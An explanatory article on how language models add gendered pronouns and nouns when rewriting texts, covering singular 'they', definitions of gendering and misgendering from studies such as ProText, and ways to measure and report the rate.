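# Gendered pronouns that language models add when they rewrite a text

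## How English marks gender and what a rewrite can change

When language models rewrite or summarise a text, they sometimes call a person *he* or *she* although the original gave only a name, an occupation or *they*. An example appears in *ProText*, a study from Apple (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026). In April 2025 the researchers gave Google's model Gemini 2.0 Flash an informal note about a social worker who had visited to discuss changes to the house that would help the writer's grandmother. They asked for a more humorous version. In the output the social worker "graced us with her presence" and a few lines later became "the nice lady".

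The note doesn't indicate whether the social worker is a woman or a man. It mentions the social worker twice, both times as "the social worker" and never with a pronoun. The word *her* in "more accessible for her", a phrase about the house, means grandma. If a rewrite uses *her* for the social worker, that *her* has a different referent, the particular person whom a name, noun or pronoun picks out. Giving a referent a gender for which the input held no evidence is called gendering.

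The humorous version also turns the social worker into an "Accommodation Inspector General" and the visit into a mission. Readers will take these additions for jokes, which the instruction called for, but *her* looks like a fact from the original. Someone who sees only the rewrite can't tell that the gender was added.

### What a rewrite has to supply

A language model learns from a very large amount of text to predict which word comes next. A rewrite is any output that restates a given text, whether a paraphrase, a summary, a change of tone or a correction. The model produces it word by word, and each choice depends on the instruction, the original and what the model has written so far. It writes the whole text again, including every word that refers to a person, whereas an editor marking up a page leaves most of it alone. After Gemini wrote "graced us with", the idiom would usually continue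 with a possessive and "presence", and *her*, *his* and *their* were all grammatical. "Graced us with a visit" would have needed no pronoun for the visitor.

How often such slots come up depends on the task. Kotek and colleagues list ten common kinds of rewrite. In six of them the people in the text can stay much as they were: paraphrase, simplification, adaptation for a particular audience, a set of alternative versions, a change of tone and a change of style. Even a paraphrase can create a need for pronouns, though. In one *ProText* note, the writer asks for the new address of somebody called Leslie and repeats the name four times in four short sentences without using a pronoun. English prose normally moves to a pronoun after the first mention, so making this note flow better would probably mean adding one. Elaboration adds sentences, and each new sentence about a person needs some way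 to refer to that person. A summary has less room, but it often combines two statements about somebody into one sentence, usually with a pronoun. Correction, which is not on the list, should change references the least, because a reference that is already grammatical doesn't need correcting.

The remaining two kinds, turning a text into a dialogue and changing its point of view, alter who is speaking. *I* and *you* have no gender in English, while *he* and *she* do, so changing the third person to the first removes the need for a gendered pronoun. Changing the first person to the third requires other words in place of *I*. A request for a journalistic style has the same effect, because news reports are not normally written in the first person. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a first-person note about straying onto national park land while hunting, in which the writer did not mention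 being a man. When they asked for a journalistic version, the result began, "A local hunter recently found himself in a confrontation with a park warden".

However, a new third-person reference does not have to be gendered. Given the same instruction and a note that began "My partner (Parker) wants to go skydiving", the same model wrote that "an individual has found themselves at a crossroads". The two sentences use the same idiom, and English allowed either pronoun in both. A rewrite can also add gender without changing the perspective. The humorous rewrite kept *I* and *we* but still made the social worker a woman.

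### From pronouns to occupations

English shows a person's gender in few places. Articles, adjectives, verbs and the pronouns *I*, *you*, *we* and *they* don't change with gender. A writer could write about "the social worker" for ten pages without having to specify the person's gender. The places where gender does show vary considerably in how much a reader can learn from them.

The strongest indication of gender is the third-person singular pronoun *he* or *she*, in any form, which overrides whatever the reader expected. In another *ProText* note, a firefighter is ready for the next day's drill and is then referred to as *she*. Many people associate firefighting with men, but the pronoun shows that this firefighter is a woman.

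Nouns can also indicate gender. Kotek, in a plain-language account of the study, separates words that show gender in their form, such as *stewardess*, from words such as *nun* and *mother*, which strongly imply it without a special ending. Role nouns, the words for a person's job or function, often come in sets such as *fireman*, *firewoman* and *firefighter*, in which the neutral word names the job without indicating gender. Some nouns ending in *-man* are weaker evidence of gender than they look, since writers have long used *chairman* and *spokesman* for women as well. A gendered noun shows only the gender of the person it describes, so "my husband" doesn't establish the speaker's gender.

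By convention, the title *Mr.* is used for men, *Mrs.*, *Miss* and *Ms.* for women, and *Dr.* for anybody. The convention is strong, but a title does not determine the pronoun. One *ProText* author recalls a favourite teacher, "Miss Wren", and refers to the teacher as *they* throughout, which English grammar permits.

Names are even less reliable signs of gender. A reader will probably take Asher for a man and Ava for a woman, but hesitate over Amari or Leslie. These associations depend on which names parents have tended to give to boys and girls, and a name usually given to boys in one country may usually be given to girls in another. Kotek tentatively places names between titles and family words on one side and occupations on the other.

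Occupation words such as *nurse* and *doctor* don't state a gender, but people associate them with one because of who has mostly done the work and whom they picture doing it. "The nurse said he would call back" contains no contradiction, whereas "my mother said he would call back" makes a reader look for a second person. A gender cue is anything in the input that states or grammatically marks a referent's gender, as *she* and *my mother* do. An occupation is not a gender cue because it only makes one gender more likely, and the social worker's note gave no other evidence of gender.

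### Singular *they*

English speakers have long used *they*, *them* or *their* to refer to one person without choosing between *he* and *she*. The plural pronoun entered English around the 13th century, and the singular use followed soon after. Mental Floss' *The 600-Year History of the Singular 'They'*, citing the linguist Dennis Baron, gives the earliest known example as a line in the poem *William and the Werewolf*, from 1375. According to Merriam-Webster's *Singular 'They'*, the singular use has been continuous since the late 1300s, and Emily Dickinson's writing includes examples.

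From the middle of the 18th century, grammarians objected that a plural word could not stand for one person, and they recommended *he* for a person of either sex. In 1850 the British Parliament similarly provided by law that masculine words in its acts should include females. *The Elements of Style*, a widely used American handbook, still told writers in 1979 to use *he* after words like *everybody*. Such advice has since lost most of its support, but it left a large body of English prose in which *he* does not reliably mean a man.

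Singular *they* takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person, so "the roofer comes" becomes "they come". Merriam-Webster's *A Note on the Nonbinary 'They'* compares it with *you*, which also began as a plural and kept its plural verb, as in "you are". Changing *he* or *she* to *they* can therefore also require changing the verb. *They, Them, Theirs* (Sun, Webster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "His dream is to be a fireman when he grows up." In the neutral version, *grows* becomes *grow* because its subject is now *they*, but *is* stays the same because its subject is the dream. *Her* becomes *their* in "This is her pen" and *them* in "This pen belongs to her". The researchers' rule-based program sometimes missed a verb, and once produced "They sing in the shower and dances in the dark."

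Singular *they* has two uses. The older one is for a person whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, as in Merriam-Webster's "Ask each of the students what they want for lunch." The newer one, which the dictionary added in September 2019, is for someone who identifies as neither male nor female and whose own pronoun is *they*, as in "This is my friend, Jay. I met them at work." A model that changes *they* to *he* for a roofer may guess correctly if the writer didn't know the roofer's gender, but the change is always wrong if *they* is the roofer's own pronoun. It is often unclear from a short text which use the writer intended.

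Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, distinguishes plural *they*, which refers to a group, from two singular kinds. The generic singular refers to no one in particular ("any expert worth their salt"), and the specific singular refers to an individual ("our lawyer and their trainees"). That individual may be someone whose gender the listener does not know, or someone nonbinary, such as the philosopher Judith Butler, one of Hartmann's examples. Notes and emails are mostly about particular people, so the specific singular matters most when they are rewritten.

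Singular *they* is also easy to misread as a plural. Kotek and colleagues found several cases in the output of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model changed a roofer, about whom the writer had said "They came pretty quickly", into "these guys", and a neighbour, "Mr. Jackson", into a whole family of Jacksons. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) hypothesizes that models have trouble with singular *they* partly because it is much rarer than the plural. Newer models can tell the two apart when asked. Hartmann had people and models sort 174 uses of *they* from Reddit into the three kinds. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators, although the best individual annotator reached 95.7%. But a model told to make a note funnier is not asked to classify the pronoun, so a high score on the sorting task does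 not guarantee that it will keep a singular *they* singular when it rewrites a text.

Current style guides accept singular *they*, some more strongly than others. APA Style, the standard in psychology and much of social science, endorses it because it "helps writers avoid making assumptions about gender", as quoted by Royal Roads University. The MLA, whose style is common in the humanities, encourages writers to accept it for much the same reason, according to the handout *Resources for using “they” as a singular pronoun*. The Chicago Manual of Style, which many book publishers follow, still advised against the generic use in formal writing in its 2017 edition. The 18th edition reversed this and endorses *they* for a person whose gender is unknown, unspecified or "concealed for reasons of privacy", according to Chicago's *What’s New in the 18th Edition*. Chicago calls all of these uses "generic",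 including some that Hartmann would call specific. All three guides tell writers to respect a person's own pronoun, as Spaček notes in *Style Guide for Gender-Inclusive Writing*.

The Associated Press, whose stylebook governs much American journalism, is the most cautious of the four. Poynter (2017) reported that the AP had accepted singular *they* for the first time, "in limited cases". The AP still advised writers to reword the sentence where possible. In a later edition, Poynter reported, the AP asks journalists to use *they* as much as possible for people who use that pronoun. Ragan's *What Grammar Girl wants you to know about AP style* adds that writers should make sure readers understand that only one person is meant. Even under the AP's rules, then, a model that turns a note into a news story can handle a person of unknown gender by rewording the sentence, or by using *they* where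 rewording would be clumsy.

### Other languages

All of this is specific to English. In German, French and Arabic, nouns, adjectives or verbs can change form with a person's gender, so a text contains many more cues. In French, "the social worker arrived" is either "l'assistante sociale est arrivée" or "l'assistant social est arrivé", so the original usually indicates the gender, though writers also use the masculine when they do not know. French possessives, however, agree with the noun that follows, so "sa présence" can mean either "his presence" or "her presence". In Chinese and Japanese sentences, most words that refer to people do not mark gender. Turkish has a single pronoun for *he* and *she*, so a translation into English may need a pronoun that the Turkish does not determine. Sun and colleagues point out that many definitions of the translation task require the system to pick *he*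 or *she* in such cases. They suggest that it could instead show several translations, one of them gender-neutral.

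## What counts as adding gender to a text

A rewrite adds gender if a person appears in both the input and the output, but only the output contains a gender cue for that person. The humorous note about the social worker is an example. Other rewrites are harder to classify, mainly because researchers disagree about which words are gender cues.

### The three conditions

Annotators can make mistakes when checking that a pronoun refers to the same person. For *MISGENDERMENDER*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) collected social media posts about transgender or nonbinary public figures and hired people to mark misgendering. One post used *she* for a user whom it criticized for commenting in every thread about the actor Ezra Miller. Annotators labeled the post "misgendering" because neutral words are correct for Miller, but *she* referred to the other user. After noticing errors of this kind, the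 researchers rewrote the instructions and discarded the first round of labels.

A rewrite can also refer to the same person in different words. The "Accommodation Inspector General" is still the social worker, and "a local hunter" is still the *I* of the original note. But if the model invents a colleague named Dave in an expanded version, it has added a man to the story without giving a gender to anyone already in it.

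The input is everything the model receives, including the instruction. "Make this note about my sister funnier" contains a gender cue even if the note has none. An earlier message in the same conversation could too, so there is good reason to run each text in a separate session, as Kotek and colleagues did. A cue also counts only for the person it refers to, so the *her* that meant grandma was no evidence of the social worker's gender.

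Researchers in machine translation use a similar idea. *Evaluating Gender Bias in the Translation of Gender-Neutral Languages into English* (2023) uses the term "arbitrarily gender-marked entity" for a person whose gender appears in the translation, through a pronoun or a gendered noun, but not in the source. Researchers have also disagreed about whether a person's ambiguity should depend on the translation. GATE, a translation dataset, counts a person as ambiguous only if their gender would change the translation. The speaker of "I am going to the market" is ambiguous for a translation into Hindi but not for one into Spanish, because only the Hindi sentence changes with the speaker's gender. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) drops that requirement so that a program can label each English sentence once and use the same labels for every target language.

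The same separation is useful for rewriting. A reader can tell from the input alone whether it leaves a person's gender open. Checking whether a model added a gender also requires the output, and a second rewrite of the same note might not add one.

### Misgendering and misread pronouns

Misgendering means referring to a person by a gender that conflicts with the input or with the person's identity. Checking for a conflict with identity requires information from outside the text, so Hossain and colleagues gave their annotators a profile of each public figure listing the person's gender identity, pronouns and any former name. The profile of the actor Elliot Page lists both *he* and *they*, so either pronoun is correct, while *she* would be misgendering.

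Gendering requires no such profile because it depends only on the input and the output. The same pronoun can also misgender someone, as Gemini's *her* did if the real social worker was a man. If the social worker was a woman, *her* was a correct guess, but it still counts as gendering because the note didn't indicate the social worker's gender.

Published work doesn't always distinguish "gendering" from "misgendering". Kotek and colleagues define them separately, but they label the social worker's note a "misgender example" and often write "(mis)gendering" for both. A published rate of misgendering may therefore include guesses about people whose gender the input never gave.

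Deciding which of two people an existing pronoun refers to is a different problem from adding gender. Kotek gives the sentence "The doctor called the nurse because she was late", in which either person could be late. A model whose summary begins "The nurse was late" may have misread *she*, but it hasn't added gender, because the pronoun was already in the input. Many older tests of gender bias measure how models resolve pronouns of this kind, not how often they write *she* when the input had no such pronoun. A rewrite does add gender when it takes a pronoun that clearly refers to one person and uses it for another whose gender the input didn't indicate.

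### Two published rules

*ProText* allows a rewrite to use pronouns that match the gender cues in the input, gender-neutral pronouns, or no pronouns. It does not allow a rewrite to add a gendered pronoun that the input lacked, which it calls gendering, or to change a gendered noun or pronoun to refer to a different gender, which it calls misgendering.

These provisions can conflict. Suppose a note mentions "my husband" without a pronoun and the rewrite calls him *he*. The rewrite seems to be allowed because the pronoun matches a cue in the input, but it also seems to be disallowed because the input contained no gendered pronoun. In their results, Kotek and colleagues treat any text with *they* or no pronoun as having no explicit gender information, which would make this rewrite disallowed.

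In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (2025), Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues at Microsoft check gender against the evidence in the source text rather than against a list of changes. They studied summaries of invented meetings in many languages. They record a "gender assumption" if the summary gives a gender to a participant whose gender the transcript doesn't indicate, and a "gender mistake" if the summary gives a different gender from the one in the transcript. Each summary scores 0 or 1 on each measure, so a summary that assumes a gender for three people scores the same as one that does so for one person.

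The distinction is clear in principle but was apparently hard to apply. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o as one of their judges. With earlier versions of the instructions, it counted assumptions as mistakes, so they repeated the definition of a mistake several times in the prompt.

An assumption corresponds roughly to gendering, and a mistake to misgendering judged against the input. The rules differ on the husband example. The judge is told to check whether the summary assumes a gender "without evidence" from the transcript, and the word *husband* is surely evidence. The same *he* would then be acceptable under this rule but an error under the *ProText* count. Guessing gender from a name is not acceptable under either rule. Sitaram and colleagues list assumptions based on "traditionally gendered names" among the causes of misgendering.

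GPT-4o's prompt for these summaries included the instruction to "name and specify the gender of all participants first". A summary that invents a gender still meets the definition's three conditions, but because the model was asked to specify gender, the number of assumptions does not measure how often a model adds gender unprompted.

### When the input has *they*

*ProText* counts a change from *they* to *she* as gendering. Other researchers would call it misgendering. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) give the example of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, continuing a text about an actor named Jaime. The text said that "they are known for their roles in film", and the model wrote "she played the role". The researchers take *they* to be Jaime's own pronoun, so *she* contradicts it.

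That assumption is fair for a sentence that reads like the opening of a biography, but less safe for the *ProText* roofer. A bare *they* leaves gender open, so it is not a gender cue. But "Aamari's pronouns are they/them/theirs", an example that Subramonian and colleagues take from an earlier dataset, specifies how to refer to Aamari, and *he* or *she* would conflict with it. If a bare *they* is the person's own pronoun, changing it to *she* is both gendering and misgendering.

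Sitaram and colleagues are less clear about this. Their paper counts male pronouns for a nonbinary participant as a mistake, but the instructions to the judge, GPT-4o, define a mistake only for cases where the transcript specifies male or female. It isn't obvious how GPT-4o should have judged a summary that called a nonbinary participant *he*.

### Taking gender out

A rewrite can also make the opposite error, degendering, by replacing gendered words with neutral ones even though the input gave the person's gender. One *ProText* note praised a florist and asked for "his card". Gemini's humorous version used *they* and "this botanical wizard" for the florist. This can't be gendering, because *his* was a cue to the florist's gender.

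The *ProText* rule permits degendering. In their introduction, Sitaram and colleagues count neutral language as misgendering when the system has access to the person's preferred pronouns, though neither of their two measures clearly covers it. For a transgender man who has asked people to call him *he*, a switch to *they* can be a familiar kind of slight. A florist mentioned once in a message about flowers probably loses much less, although the rewrite is still less informative than the original. Kotek writes that the *ProText* researchers "agonized quite a bit" over whether to permit degendering. Their dataset had no texts about people who had asked for particular pronouns, so they kept the simpler rule and proposed changing it for data that does.

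In the published examples, Gemini replaced *he* with *they* for a hairdresser and a graphic designer as well as for the florist. Many people associate floristry and hairdressing with women, while graphic design has no strong association. Kotek and colleagues saw no case in which a model neutralised a pronoun that fitted the stereotype. These are only a few examples, but if the pattern holds more widely, the use of neutral pronouns does not have a neutral effect, because models remove *he* for a florist but keep it for a roofer.

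### Titles, family words, names and partners

Whether a rewrite adds gender can depend on what counts as a cue, as the examples of the husband and Mrs. Thompson show. A strict definition counts only gendered pronouns in the input, while a loose one also counts gendered titles such as *Mrs.* and kinship terms (words for family members). The table applies both definitions to cases from *ProText*. The researchers wrote the husband example for their automatic grader, a language model instructed to label which pronouns an output uses for a person. Models produced the other outputs.

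| Input | Output | Strict answer | Loose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mrs. Thompson", then *they* | *she* | gendering | not gendering |
| a husband, no pronoun | *he* | gendering | not gendering |
| "Regina's spouse", later *him* | "Regina's husband" | not gendering | not gendering |
| Eli Thompson and "the husband", no pronoun | "her husband" | gendering of Eli | gendering of Eli |

One note said that Mrs. Thompson had the next day's plans sorted. It referred to her as *they* throughout and quoted a colleague, Jenny, as saying "They've got it all locked down". GPT-4o turned the note into a news item in which "she has meticulously managed all details", but left Jenny's words unchanged. A reader of only the news item could easily think that Jenny was talking about a whole team.

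Whether *she* was an addition depends on how we treat the title *Mrs.* in the note. Cao and Daumé III (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, put *Mrs.* in the same class as *mother*, words with lexical gender, where gender is part of the word's meaning. They distinguish lexical gender from social gender, the expectations that lead many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" to picture a woman. They also stress that lexical gender is a property of the word and not of the person, which is an argument for the strict answer, that *she* was added. But the writer of the note chose *Mrs.* for this particular person, and that choice conveys a gender, which calling someone a *librarian* does not.

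By the loose definition, GPT-4o didn't add a gender to Mrs. Thompson. But it did replace the writer's pronoun, and if *they* was the character's own pronoun, the change was misgendering. There is no way to know whether it was, because *ProText* required the text to use both a title associated with women and the pronoun *they*.

The loose answer, which treats *husband* as a cue for *he*, is easier to defend. Without that cue, a model expanding "my husband is late" into a longer message could avoid adding gender only by repeating the noun, calling him *they* or not mentioning him again. Yet few readers would say they had learned anything new from *he*. The strict answer is more practical because nobody has to agree on a list of gendered words, and it also guards against using the wrong pronoun for the occasional husband who uses *they*. But as a test of whether the model invented something,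 it flags too many rewrites.

Kotek and colleagues list a model's change of "spouse" to "husband" among the cases where it made a neutral noun gendered. But the input said that Regina would be "super happy to see him", and *him* is the spouse. An annotator who stopped reading at "spouse" would miss this cue, which comes later in the same sentence. Zimman points out in *Transgender language reform* (2017) that a person's pronouns don't always reveal how the person identifies, so *husband* is slightly more specific than *him*, but the model still had good evidence that the spouse was a man.

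In one input, Eli Thompson cooked dinner for "the husband" and set the table. GPT-4o's version had dinner ready "just as her husband arrived home", which makes Eli a woman. The word *husband* indicates only the husband's gender, and Eli is usually a man's name, so the model seems to have given more weight to the partner's gender than to the name. Similarly, Gemini rewrote "Emma broke up with me" using the phrase "his partner, Emma". Kotek and colleagues describe such cases as misgendering based on the assumption that couples consist of a man and a woman. But nothing in either input conflicts with the added pronoun, so "gendering" is more exact. The models could also have used a neutral pronoun. When another writer announced a marriage and looked forward to calling Joselyn "my wife", GPT-4o wrote about a local resident and "their engagement".

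A still looser answer would accept names as cues, but a name only supports a guess about gender and doesn't state it. Readers do make such guesses. When Cao and Daumé III asked people which of two names in a Wikipedia passage a pronoun referred to, accuracy fell when the researchers replaced first names with initials. *Gender, names and other mysteries* (2023), a study of translation, uses sentences with names to examine cases where the source has no reliable marker of gender. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating translations, calls a person ambiguous when the source has no "explicit" cue in its words or context.

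Accepting names as gender cues would also undermine the definition. If *Ava* is a cue because most Avas are women, then *nurse* could be one because most nurses are women. The count would then exclude every case where a model called a nurse *she*, and include only guesses that went against the stereotype.

The choice between the strict and the loose answer matters little for names and occupations, which are not gender cues under either, but a great deal for titles and kinship terms, which introduce the main person in 260 of the 640 *ProText* texts. Both answers give the same result when the term is neutral, such as *Dr.* or *partner*, or when the input already uses *he* or *she*. In the remaining texts, a pronoun counts as added under the strict answer even if it only repeats a gender the input had already conveyed. Kotek and colleagues report more gendering with titles and kinship terms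 than with names and occupations, and part of that difference may come from the rule used for counting.

### Added nouns

One rewrite called the social worker "the nice lady" as well as *her*. In another, GPT-4o changed "the same salesperson" to "the salesman". Gemini rewrote a note from someone about to marry Kelsey to say that Kelsey would "make an honest man out of me". In the published excerpts of these last two rewrites, only the noun shows the person's gender.

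*ProText* discusses all three as added gender but instructs its automatic grader to ignore nouns, so an output with "the salesman" and no pronoun gets the same label as one with "the salesperson". Subramonian and colleagues found a similar gap. They had people read 2,400 model-generated texts and found gendered nouns that the input did not warrant, as well as outputs that avoided pronouns. The automatic check they were testing misses both because it looks only at the first pronoun.

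There are good reasons to include gendered nouns. Zimman places *lady* and *guy* with pronouns and titles among the few English forms that indicate gender directly. The gender these nouns convey can also be hard to challenge. If someone says "That woman is a professor", the reply "No, she's not" disputes that she is a professor but not that she is a woman. "The nice lady did mention" works the same way, since the sentence is about what the social worker mentioned.

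Bartl and Leavy (2022), in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference*, built a program that uses three dictionaries to determine whether a noun is gendered. In each dictionary, it counts terms such as *woman* and *man* in the first 20 words of up to four definitions, then labels the noun with the more frequent gender. A majority vote among the dictionaries decides the final label. For example, the program labels *nun* feminine because a dictionary defines it as "a woman belonging to a religious order". It was right 84% of the time on nouns from a sample of Wikipedia articles. The researchers chose not to infer a noun's gender from the pronouns around it, since that could label *nurse* feminine just because more women do the job.

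Words ending in *-man* needed a separate rule. One dictionary defines *businessman* as "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business", which would make it neutral. Bartl and Leavy label such words masculine anyway, arguing that neutral and feminine alternatives are now so common that *businessman* has come to mean only men. The argument is stronger in the salesman example, because the input used the neutral word and GPT-4o replaced it. The model may have been using the word in its older, generic sense, but a reader of the rewrite will probably picture a man.

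Words that only hint at gender are better left out of the count. People tend to use *handsome* for men and *beautiful* for women, as Zimman notes, but neither word rules out the other gender. Counting them would require a judgement about stereotypes each time.

A rewrite genders a person when it refers to them with *he* or *she*, a gendered noun or a gendered title, and the input used none of these for them and did not otherwise state their gender or pronouns. In the input, *husband* and *Mrs.* count as indicating the gender of the person they describe, but a name, an occupation, a partner's gender and *they* on its own do not.

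## How the rate is measured against the input

To measure how often a model adds gender, researchers have it rewrite texts that leave a person's gender open, then record the pronouns each rewrite uses for that person. The gendering rate is the share of those texts whose rewrite adds *he* or *she*. The result depends on which texts the researchers choose, how they word the instruction, what they divide by and how accurately they label the pronouns.

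### From texts to labels

Kotek and colleagues paid 100 native English speakers from Ireland, India and the United States to write their input texts. Each writer received a type of noun, a stereotype and a pronoun, such as an occupation associated with men and the pronoun *they*, then picked the noun from a list. Of the 380 texts about a name or an occupation, only the 200 that use *they* or no pronoun for the main person can show gendering. The other 180 already contain *he* or *she*, so they test whether the model keeps the pronoun.

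Other people mentioned in the input can affect which pronouns a model adds. Kotek and colleagues noticed that models sometimes confused a second person's gender with the main person's. Subramonian and colleagues noticed that models tended to reuse one person's pronouns for everybody else, for example by calling both a doctor and a patient *she*. Neither group measured the effect. The note about the social worker refers to a grandmother as *her*, which may have contributed to the *her* in Gemini's version. A cleaner input would mention nobody else, or would refer to other people without gendered pronouns.

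After the model rewrites a text, the evaluator has to find the same person in the output. A program can do much of this for news articles, which usually give full names. Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, matched a person in a summary to one in the article if the last names agreed and the summary gave the right first name or a title. They checked 140 summaries by hand and found 2 errors in 208 matches. People in informal notes are harder to match, because a phrase like "the nice lady" contains no name.

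The next step is to label the pronouns that the output uses for the person as *he*, *she*, *they*, none or a mixture. Kotek and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, to do this and then checked its labels by hand. The instructions required the model to list each pronoun with the noun or name it stood for, which makes a wrong match easier to spot. They also included the pronoun that the person was supposed to have, which may help the model find the right person but may also bias it towards the expected label.

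Comparing the labels with the input is then easy.

### Two shortcuts that can mislead

Reading whole outputs is slow, so researchers have looked for faster methods. One is to put a blank in a sentence and compute which pronoun the model assigns the highest probability there. Another is to let the model write freely but have a program check only the first pronoun. Subramonian and colleagues compared the two on three datasets in which a person's pronoun was *he*, *she*, *they* or the newer gender-neutral pronoun *xe*. They converted each dataset so that both methods could run on the same cases, and tested two sizes each of the open models Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Mixtral, all released by the end of 2024. For the free writing, each model produced five continuations of each text, each 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

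The two methods gave conflicting results on 20.2% of cases, and on 24.2% of those with *xe*. Their agreement on the rest is weaker evidence than it seems, because two unrelated tests that each pass 90% of cases will agree on 82% by chance. On a dataset built from fixed sentence templates, the correlation between the methods was close to zero for most models and pronouns. It was between about 0.4 and 0.76 on a dataset where the blanks came from sentences the models had written. The researchers concluded that the models would rarely have produced the template sentences on their own.

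In the hand check of 2,400 continuations, two of the researchers agreed on 96% of the pronoun labels in a shared sample of 200. The first-pronoun rule missed errors that came later in a text and flagged pronouns that didn't refer to the person. In a continuation about a dietitian whose pronoun was *he*, the first pronoun was *them*, which referred to "things". The program counted this as misgendering, although the model later called the dietitian *he*. The rule also treats an output without pronouns as correct, so a model could score well by repeating the person's name.

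Every text in this study indicated the person's pronoun, so the 20.2% is a rate of misgendering and can't be used as a rate of gendering. A fill-in-the-blank test is even less suitable for measuring gendering because it forces the model to choose a pronoun, whereas a model rewriting a text can repeat the noun or leave the person out.

### Four measures from the same labels

Suppose a model rewrites N texts that contain no gender cue, once each. Let *h* be the number of rewrites that add *he*, *s* the number that add *she*, and *t* the number that use only *they*. The rest use no pronoun for the person. A rewrite that uses both *he* and *she* for one person counts as gendering but needs a separate label. Let *m* be the number of added pronouns that match the gender commonly associated with the noun or name.

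In an invented example, a model rewrites 100 texts, 50 about nurses and 50 about plumbers. It uses no pronoun in 60 rewrites, *they* in 10, *she* in 24 and *he* in 6. Nurses account for 22 of the 24 uses of *she*, and plumbers account for 5 of the 6 uses of *he*.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Gendering rate | (h + s) / N | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Rate among outputs with a pronoun | (h + s) / (h + s + t) | 30 / 40 = 75% |
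| Share of *she* among added pronouns | s / (h + s) | 24 / 30 = 80% |
| Stereotype alignment | m / (h + s) | 27 / 30 = 90% |

Both 30% and 75% are correct descriptions of this model. Somebody who asks for a rewrite will get an added gender 30% of the time, and when the model uses a pronoun, it chooses *he* or *she* 75% of the time.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a second model uses no pronoun in 20 rewrites, *they* in 40, and *he* or *she* in 40. Its gendering rate is 40%, worse than the first model's 30%, but its rate among outputs with a pronoun is 50%, better than the first model's 75%. The first model usually avoids pronouns but seldom uses *they*, while the second uses pronouns more often and uses *they* in half of those cases. A company that wants to keep invented genders out of its documents should prefer the first model. A researcher who wants to know whether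 a model has learned to use singular *they* will learn more from the second measure.

Another weakness of the second measure is that its denominator depends on each model's own output. If one model uses pronouns mainly in long, chatty rewrites and another uses them everywhere, the comparison covers different kinds of text. Some studies narrow the denominator further. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) had ChatGPT and the open model Vicuna complete sentences about people with made-up names such as Pelcrad. The study dropped every completion that made the person neither male nor female, which removed 24.3% of the data for ChatGPT and 7.8% for Vicuna. That is reasonable for a study of whether the sound of a name suggests a gender, but the remaining data can't show how often each model left the gender open.

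Publishing the separate counts is safer because readers can then compute whichever rate they need. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a test of whether models use a person's stated pronoun, similarly separates correct pronouns, replaced pronouns and missing ones.

The share of *she* and the stereotype alignment also depend on the mix of nouns. A model that always adds *she* would have an alignment of 100% on texts about nurses and 0% on texts about plumbers. Reporting each group separately avoids this problem and can also reveal differences in the gendering rate, which in the invented example is 46% for nurses and 14% for plumbers. The alignment measure has to exclude nouns without a strong association, since neither pronoun would match. For those nouns, the share of *he* among added pronouns shows whether the model defaults to *he*.

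### Samples, prompts and swapped nouns

Models choose words partly at random, so a model can add *she* to a text in one rewrite and no pronoun in the next. Sampling each text several times gives a better estimate for that text, but the benefit of extra samples soon shrinks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the chance of a given result varies evenly across texts from 0 to 100%. Two samples per text reduce the variance of the overall average by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of samples can reduce it by more than two-thirds. The rest comes from the choice of texts, and only adding more texts will reduce it.

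Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls it. A model that writes *she* in 60% of its rewrites of a note at the usual setting might do so every time at temperature zero, and the measured rate would then apply to a setting that people may not be using.

The wording of the instruction also affects which pronouns a model chooses. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction, and compared the probabilities of *he*, *she* and *they*. They measured the change as half the sum of the absolute differences in these probabilities. If new wording moved *he* from 70% to 30% and *they* from 20% to 60%, with *she* staying at 10%, the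 change would be 0.4. The measured change averaged about 0.5 for most of the models. Prompts that looked more like a test of gender bias produced more *they* and less *he*.

A study that makes its purpose obvious may underestimate gendering. But Gao and Kreiss didn't test rewriting, and some of their prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun", so changing "make this funnier" to "make this more amusing" would probably have a smaller effect. Gao and Kreiss recommend using a varied set of prompts and reporting the range of results. Kotek and colleagues used two prompts, neither of which mentioned gender.

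Researchers can test whether the word *nurse* led to *she* by changing only that word in the text. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of models that rank emergency patients by urgency, includes several such swaps. One changes "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another keeps the gender and replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, a name with the same gender and racial associations. The second swap is a useful control that shows how much the output changes when only the name changes. The researchers did not swap gender in 22 cases, such as pregnancies, where the result would have been implausible.

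Rewriting studies face the same limit, because not every sentence suits every occupation. "The roofer called to say the appointment has moved" works equally well about a social worker, but a roofer is unlikely to visit about funds for grandma's care. *ProText* uses a new text for each noun, so a difference between nurses and doctors in its results could partly reflect what people chose to write about them.

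A model's rate can also be compared with that of people given the same notes and instructions. A model that added a gender in 30% of cases would be close to ordinary practice if people did so in 25%, but far from it if they did so in 2%. The human rate would show how much of the behaviour comes from the task, though it wouldn't make an added gender correct. The people shouldn't know the purpose of the study, for the same reason that the prompts shouldn't reveal it. Kotek and colleagues compared two models with each other but not with human writers.

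### Bias that was already in the articles

A summary can mention more men than women because the article did. Steen and Markert counted gendered words such as *he*, *sister* and *father* in two large collections of news articles. Male words made up 62% of these words in the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 74% in XSum. Articles with more male words were more often about sport, and those with more female words were more often about family.

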